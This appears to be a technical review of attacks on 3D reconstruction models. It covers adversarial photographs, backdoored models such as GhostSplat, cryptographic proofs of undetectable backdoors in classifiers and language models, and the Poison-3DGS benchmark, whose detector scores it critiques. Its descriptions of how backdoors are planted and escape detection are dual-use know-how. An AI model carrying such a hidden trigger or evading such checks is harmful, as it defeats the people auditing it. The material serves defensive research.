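Photographs prepared on one model did much less harm to another, and Qiao and colleagues conclude that the attack doesn't transfer well. PSNR may understate the harm, though, since in the worst cases LPIPS (higher is worse) rose from 0.17 to 0.31 on NoPoSplat and from 0.27 to 0.45 on AnySplat.

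The researchers also attacked models without using their weights, by submitting altered photographs and measuring how bad the results were. On some models, this did nearly as much damage as using the weights. The damage could also increase abruptly. On one scene, one version of the attack left DepthSplat's PSNR at 23.7 decibels with changes of 2 levels but cut it to 6.0 with changes of 4. But at the paper's settings, a full run of that version needs about 800,000 reconstructions for a single pair of photographs. A commercial service would charge for those requests and could easily notice them.

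AdvSplat visibly ruins the scene, whereas GhostSplat leaves most of the scene intact and adds content the attacker chooses. An attacker using AdvSplat must also calculate new changes for every scene. However, downloading a model from a trusted source protects a user against GhostSplat but not against AdvSplat.

### Undetectable backdoors in classifiers

Most of the defences against GhostSplat failed. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that, for some classifiers, a reliable test for backdoors is impossible under standard cryptographic assumptions.

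They imagine a bank that hires a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company returns an accurate classifier but keeps a secret key that lets it reverse any decision by slightly changing the application. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish this classifier from an honestly trained one.

If the bank can only submit applications and read the decisions, the company can backdoor any classifier. It adds a component that checks the input for a valid digital signature and reverses the decision if one is present. Nobody without the key can produce such a signature. The proof assumes only the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Someone who inspects the weights may still find the component.

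A stronger theorem covers a bank that can examine the weights and the training data. It applies to a simple type of classifier:

decision = sign of Σ wᵢ·cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))

Here x is the application. An honest company draws the lists of numbers gᵢ from a bell-shaped distribution, keeps them fixed, and learns only the weights wᵢ. The dishonest company instead draws each gᵢ so that its product with the secret key, k, is very close to a whole number plus a half. Adding k to x then shifts every cosine by about half a cycle, which reverses the sign of each cosine and of the sum, and so reverses the decision.

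Detecting the altered gᵢ is at least as hard as solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Lattice problems also underlie encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. A similar theorem for neural networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, a common type of artificial neuron, relies on the difficulty of finding a small group of points, all linked to one another, hidden in a random graph. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (2026) notes that, despite decades of effort, nobody has found an efficient method for groups much smaller than the square root of the number of points in the graph.

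Both theorems assume that the company chooses the random numbers for training. If the bank could supply them or verify that the company chose them honestly, this attack would fail.

In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built the cosine version with ordinary scientific software and found no sign of the backdoor in statistical tests. But an undetectable backdoor is not necessarily powerful, and Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) report in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that someone without the key can efficiently find input changes that work better than the company's own.

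### Why the theorem leaves 3D models open

Goldwasser and colleagues define a backdoor as a way to reverse a yes-or-no decision. GhostSplat has to make thousands of Gaussians form a particular object, and reversing the sign of every feature wouldn't do that. Their theorems about visible weights require fixed random features, whereas feed-forward 3D models learn their features through many layers.

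Later work relaxes some of these limits. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, edit the weights of ordinary pre-trained image classifiers and prove that the edited model is hard to distinguish from the original with random noise added to its weights. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, object that models with such added noise do not occur naturally. The objection is relevant to GhostSplat because its attacker republishes a public model, so users can compare its weights with the originals, as they can with altered text encoders.

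Bogdanov and colleagues extend undetectable backdoors to deep networks that output numbers instead of decisions. Their backdoor makes two different inputs give almost the same output, which is very different from inserting a chosen object. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) covers language models, so generators are not exempt in principle. But Bogdanov and colleagues point out that its method is far from practical, and even its models without a backdoor must contain deliberately scrambled circuits.

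Results about classifiers can also fail for generators. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, studied altered inputs, as in AdvSplat, rather than backdoors. They proved that every learnable classification task has either an attack that fools all defenders or a defence that stops all attackers, provided the opponents have only about the square root of the winner's computing resources. They also constructed a generative task that has neither when the gap in resources is slightly smaller.

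GhostSplat plants its backdoor through training examples, which may help the defender. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a theorem about backdoors whose trigger rule enters a model only through the labels of poisoned examples. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training procedure and learn to recognise the trigger about as well as the backdoored model does. Kaneko tested this on language models. For GhostSplat, the defender would first need enough triggered photographs, and the theorem doesn't show how to get them.

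A defender may also be able to remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves this is possible for some tasks, depending on how the correct answers behave. The stronger fine-tuning of pixelSplat also worked without anyone identifying the trigger, but no proof guarantees it would work on another model.

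## Poison-3DGS: at which stage of reconstruction poisoning can be detected

RemedyGS checks the photographs for Poison-splat, while StealthAttack may be easier to find in the initial point cloud. A defender who doesn't know which attack to expect has to decide which stage to check. In June 2026, Bui-Huynh and colleagues released Poison-3DGS, a benchmark that tests detectors at all four stages of 3DGS reconstruction: the photographs, the recovered geometry, the fitting and the final model. No stage was best for detecting every attack, and the clearest evidence sometimes appeared at a later stage than the one the attacker had altered.

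### The scenes and the detectors

The benchmark contains 37 clean scenes and 414 altered variants, about 11 per scene. It uses four kinds of alteration. StealthAttack makes an object appear from one viewpoint, and Poison-splat makes the model grow. The other two, 3D-GSW and GuardSplat, are watermarks, which hide a message in a finished model so that its owner can prove where the model came from.

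Poison-3DGS tested 15 detectors, none of which were trained on poisoned scenes. Each detector could use only the data that exist at its own stage of reconstruction.

Three of the four photograph detectors look for signs of image editing. The fourth, SoftPatch+, looks for patches that stand out from the scene's other photographs. Each scene gets the score of its most suspicious photograph.

At the geometry stage, four networks measure how well the photographs agree on a single 3D scene. Two other networks describe each point in the initial point cloud by its position, colour and surface direction, and a separate program picks out the unusual points.

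The two training detectors use gradients, which measure how strongly each photograph moves the Gaussians. One looks for unusually large gradients and the other for an unusual pattern of gradients across the photographs.

For the final model, three networks each turn the whole cloud of Gaussians into a list of numbers, z. The detector compares this list with the average for clean scenes, μ:

score = −z·μ

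Both lists are scaled to length 1, so the score is lowest when they point in the same direction. A scene therefore looks suspicious if it differs from the average clean scene.

The table gives the highest AUROC at each stage and, in brackets, the same detector's FPR@95.

| Alteration | Photographs | Geometry | Training | Final model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| StealthAttack | 0.768 (0.622) | 0.766 (0.892) | 0.780 (0.784) | 0.681 (0.946) |
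| Poison-splat | 0.496 (0.892) | 0.594 (0.892) | 0.598 (0.919) | 0.806 (0.486) |
| 3D-GSW | – | – | – | 0.689 (0.919) |
| GuardSplat | – | – | – | 0.488 (0.973) |

The watermarks have scores only for the final model because the owner adds them after the reconstruction is finished.

### How Poison-splat becomes easier to detect

Poison-splat alters only the photographs, but the best detector that examined the photographs did no better than guessing. Evidence of poisoning builds up during fitting, and the final model has far more Gaussians, packed more densely, than a clean model of the same scene.

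The best detector, with an AUROC of 0.806, uses Gaussian-MAE, a network trained to fill in missing properties of Gaussians. A detector using SceneSplat, which is trained to recognise what a scene contains, scored 0.492. That makes sense, because excess Gaussians don't change which objects or rooms a scene shows.

Any evidence of this attack in the final model must already be present in the photographs, since anyone who has them can fit a model and run the same test on it. Fitting the model turns faint evidence into a form that existing detectors can pick up.

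Evidence in the final model also comes too late to prevent the harm from this attack, because the service has already used the memory and time that the attacker wanted it to waste. The service could still refuse the customer's next upload, but to avoid the waste on the first one, it has to detect the attack in the photographs or early in the fitting.

The training detectors measured gradients and scored 0.598 at best. They may have missed an obvious sign, the number of Gaussians, which grows during fitting and is easy for a service to log. However, it is hard to know what count to expect, because clean scenes varied widely in the tests by Lu and colleagues. A count that is normal for a garden might be far too high for a single toy.

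### Where StealthAttack leaves evidence

StealthAttack affects three stages of reconstruction. It pastes an object into one photograph, which SoftPatch+ can detect. It also adds false points that make the initial cloud unusually dense in places, and noise in the other photographs that disturbs the fitting. The best detection scores at the three stages are almost equal.

The training score is the least useful of the three because it seems to come mainly from the noise, which only an attacker who controls the fitting software can add. If the attacker also runs that software, the victim never sees the training records. If the victim runs an untampered copy on a published dataset, there is no added noise to detect, although the false points alone can be enough for the attack to succeed. The training score would help mainly when an attacker has tampered with the victim's own software and the victim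 keeps separate records.

The final-model score of 0.681 is surprisingly low, given how few Gaussians the full attack leaves. The networks that summarise the final model may not capture its overall size. If so, simply comparing its number of Gaussians with that of an unpoisoned model fitted to the same photographs could work better.

### Two watermarks in the finished model

Jang, Park and colleagues (2024) designed the *3D-GSW* watermark to survive both editing of the rendered pictures and tampering with the model. The program first deletes Gaussians that contribute almost nothing to the picture and splits some of the Gaussians in finely detailed areas. It then adjusts the remaining Gaussians until a decoder network can read the hidden message in a render from any direction. On average, the decoder read 97% of the bits in a 32-bit message correctly, and renders had a peak signal-to-noise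 ratio of 35.1 decibels relative to the originals.

Because the method changes both shape and colour, the final-model detectors had a chance of noticing it. Removing about 28% of the Gaussians hardly affected the pictures, and the average file for the Mip-NeRF 360 scenes shrank from 834 to 640 megabytes. A model with almost no redundant Gaussians differs from ordinary 3DGS output, a trace that the benchmark's explanation doesn't mention. That trace alone doesn't reveal a watermark, since people also prune models to save space.

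*GuardSplat* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) leaves a smaller trace by keeping every Gaussian's position, shape and opacity fixed and adding a small offset to the numbers that describe its colour. The decoder read 99.0% of the bits in a 32-bit message correctly, and image quality was 39.4 decibels. When the researchers allowed all the properties to change, accuracy was 98.8% and image quality fell to 36.6 decibels. Restricting the change to colour therefore made the watermark less visible without reducing the decoder's accuracy.

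None of the three final-model detectors found GuardSplat, probably because of their scoring method. A watermarked kitchen is much more like the original kitchen than the average clean scene, so ordinary differences between scenes easily hide the watermark's effect.

Chen and colleagues had already tested whether software could detect their watermark, GuardSplat, by running StegExpose on an equal mix of marked and unmarked renders. GuardSplat was harder to detect than the competing methods. But StegExpose looks for messages hidden in the lowest bits of pixel values, and GuardSplat doesn't store its message there. *IBRSteG* (2026), which describes another way to hide information in Gaussians, also uses StegExpose and adds a statistical test of the Gaussians themselves. It notes that dedicated detectors for hidden data in 3DGS models are scarce. GuardSplat's score of 0.488 may therefore reflect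 a lack of suitable tools as much as the quality of the concealment.

### What the best score means in use

The best result in the benchmark is Gaussian-MAE's 0.806 on Poison-splat, with an FPR@95 of 0.486. Suppose a service runs this detector on 10,000 scenes, 1% of them poisoned.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 poisoned scenes | 95 | 5 |
| 9,900 clean scenes | about 4,810 | about 5,090 |

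Only about 2% of the alarms are correct (95 of roughly 4,900), compared with 1% if every scene were flagged.

The detector is more useful for ruling out poisoning. Only about one in 1,000 of the scenes it doesn't flag is poisoned, compared with one in 100 overall. A service could use it to clear half of its scenes and apply a slower, more precise test to the rest. The alarms would be more reliable if the service already had reason to suspect poisoning. If half of the scenes were poisoned, about two thirds of the alarms would be correct.

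A stricter threshold would produce fewer false alarms but miss more attacks. If 1% of scenes are poisoned and the detector catches 95% of them, it can wrongly flag no more than about 1% of clean scenes if half of its alarms are to be correct. The benchmark is too small to measure such a low rate, because one false alarm among its 37 clean scenes is already 2.7%. Even for the false-alarm rate of 0.486 (18 of 37 scenes), the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to two thirds.

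### Which differences between stages are real

Bui-Huynh and colleagues conclude that StealthAttack is easiest to detect from its training behaviour, where the best AUROC is 0.780, compared with 0.768 from the photographs. That difference is too small to support a ranking, because with 37 clean scenes an AUROC near 0.77 has a margin of error of at least 0.06 in either direction, by a standard approximation, however many poisoned variants the test includes. The order also reverses on FPR@95, where detection from the photographs wrongly flags 62% of clean scenes and detection from the training behaviour wrongly flags 78%.

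The difference for Poison-splat, 0.806 against 0.496, is far too large to be chance, so these particular detectors do find the attack more easily in the final model. The photographs may still contain considerable evidence of it, as one of the benchmark's own results suggests.

MVSS-Net, one of the detectors of edited images, had an AUROC of 0.290 on Poison-splat photographs. This is well below 0.5, which means it tended to give poisoned scenes lower suspicion scores than clean ones. Reversing the scores would give an AUROC of 0.710. MVSS-Net detects edges around pasted areas and uneven noise, so a texture spread over the whole picture may hide the small irregularities that raise the scores of clean photographs. A defender couldn't have known in advance to reverse the scores, but the result shows that poisoned and clean photographs differ measurably.

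The benchmark scores each scene by its most suspicious photograph, which probably also makes Poison-splat look harder to detect than it is. This method suits StealthAttack, which pastes its object into only one photograph. Poison-splat works only if it alters most of the photographs, so averaging the scores of all of them would use more of the evidence.

### Detectors trained on examples

Training a detector on poisoned examples improves detection much more than choosing a particular stage does. The RemedyGS detector, which Li and colleagues trained on Poison-splat pictures, classified 94% to 99% of pictures correctly. If 1% of pictures were poisoned and the detector erred equally often on clean and poisoned ones, between 14% and 61% of its alarms would be correct, depending on the dataset. A service could do better by requiring many suspicious pictures before it flagged a scene. The benchmark's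 scores therefore understate how well detectors can do.

Trained detectors also help with finished models. In *Fake3DGS*, Di Nucci, Catalini and colleagues (2026) built a set of more than 41,000 scenes, half of them altered by one of two editing programs. The edits followed written instructions, such as changing grass to snow or a toy sheep to a toy giraffe. A detector trained on the properties of the Gaussians was 98.9% accurate. When trained on one editing program and tested on the other, it was still more than 98% accurate.

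These edits are much more obvious than a watermark, and the test was also fairly easy. Different edited versions of the same scene could appear in both the training and test data, so the detector may have partly learned to recognise scenes. The edited models had also gone through an extra round of fitting, which might leave its own traces. The results still suggest that final models contain much more usable evidence than the scores in Poison-3DGS imply.

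None of the attackers in Poison-3DGS tried to evade the detectors, which may have inflated the scores. Some evidence would be easy to remove. A StealthAttack user, for example, could leave out the noise and lose little. Poison-splat's main evidence, the extra Gaussians, is harder to remove because the attack uses them to waste the service's resources. An attacker could still arrange them differently, which might fool Gaussian-MAE.

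### Are watermarks poisoning?

Poison-3DGS counts both watermarks as attacks, although their designers made them to protect owners. Neither causes the model to fail in a way its user would notice. In *Position* (Deng, Nakra and Wu, 2026), the adversary is the person trying to remove or forge the watermark, not the person who added it.

GuardSplat's low score is good for an artist who wants to track stolen copies, because a reliable detector would help thieves find marked files. For a user worried about sabotage, an alarm caused by a watermark is a false alarm. The benchmark also reports an overall score for each final-model detector, the best being 0.619, but that score combines StealthAttack and Poison-splat with these harmless cases.

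Watermarks are still a reasonable test of whether a detector can find subtle changes made after training, since an attacker could use similar methods. But the benchmark doesn't include GaussTrap, which hides a false image in a finished scene. Adding it would be more informative about malicious models than adding another watermark.

### What a combined detector would need

Different attacks leave evidence at different stages, so a defender would want to combine several detectors, which Bui-Huynh and colleagues did not do. The simplest combination flags a scene whenever any one detector does, but this raises the false alarm rate. Four detectors that each wrongly flag 5% of clean scenes would together flag about 19% if their mistakes were independent. To keep the total at 5%, each could wrongly flag only about 1.3%. Measuring a rate that low takes many hundreds of clean scenes, far more than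 the benchmark has.

A program could instead learn how much weight to give each detector. It would need scenes poisoned by several kinds of attack, with some attacks and scenes kept out of training to test whether it works on new ones. It would also have to work when a stage is missing, as when a model is downloaded without its photographs. Combining detectors helps most if they make different mistakes, which can't be determined from the benchmark's separate scores.

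Comparing stages might be more useful than adding up their scores. A service can't tell from the number of Gaussians alone whether a scene is too large, but it could fit the same photographs twice, once as uploaded and once after smoothing, and compare the counts. In Li and colleagues' tests, the poisoned "bonsai" scene needed 6.2 million Gaussians without smoothing and 0.8 million with it. The original clean scene needed 1.3 million, and smoothing would be unlikely to reduce that by as large a factor unless it removed most of the scene's real detail. The method would need testing on clean scenes full of grass or leaves, and the second fit would take extra computing time.

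### What an outside auditor can see

Access limits the choice of detector more than accuracy does. The table shows what different people can usually examine.

| Who is checking | Photographs | Geometry | Training | Final model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Service that fits the scene | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it keeps records | Yes |
| User of a published dataset | Yes | Yes | Their own run only | Their own model |
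| Person who downloads a finished scene | No | No | No | Yes |
| Visitor to a scene streamed from a website | No | No | No | Rendered views only |

A user who downloads a finished scene can use only the detectors in the last column of the benchmark, whose best scores are 0.681 for StealthAttack and 0.806 for Poison-splat. Someone who can see only rendered views has even less information. In the Fake3DGS tests, detectors that used only rendered views were up to 92% accurate on familiar editing programs, but between 73% and 84% accurate on unfamiliar ones.

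*GS-Checker* (Han, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to find altered Gaussians using only the finished file. The method renders the scene from many positions and uses an existing detector to mark areas that look edited. It then counts, for each Gaussian, the views that show it in a marked area. It classes Gaussians with high counts as altered and those with very low counts as authentic. It compares the uncertain ones with both groups and moves them towards the group they resemble more closely in position, shape, opacity and colour.

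This method compares parts of one scene with each other, so natural differences between scenes don't affect it. It should work best when somebody has replaced a single object. GuardSplat changes every Gaussian, which leaves no authentic part for comparison. StealthAttack's object is visible from so few positions that the other views would probably outweigh the ones that show it.

A watermark's decoder could help an outside auditor, if it is available. Deng and colleagues list 3D-GSW's decoder as public and GuardSplat's as private. A decoder returns a string of bits for any picture, so one reading can't show that a scene is watermarked. But getting the same string for renders from opposite sides of a scene would be good evidence of a watermark, if this did not also happen with clean scenes.

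To detect StealthAttack, an auditor would do better to ask for the original photographs, refit the scene from a newly computed point cloud, and check whether any object in the published model is missing from the new one.
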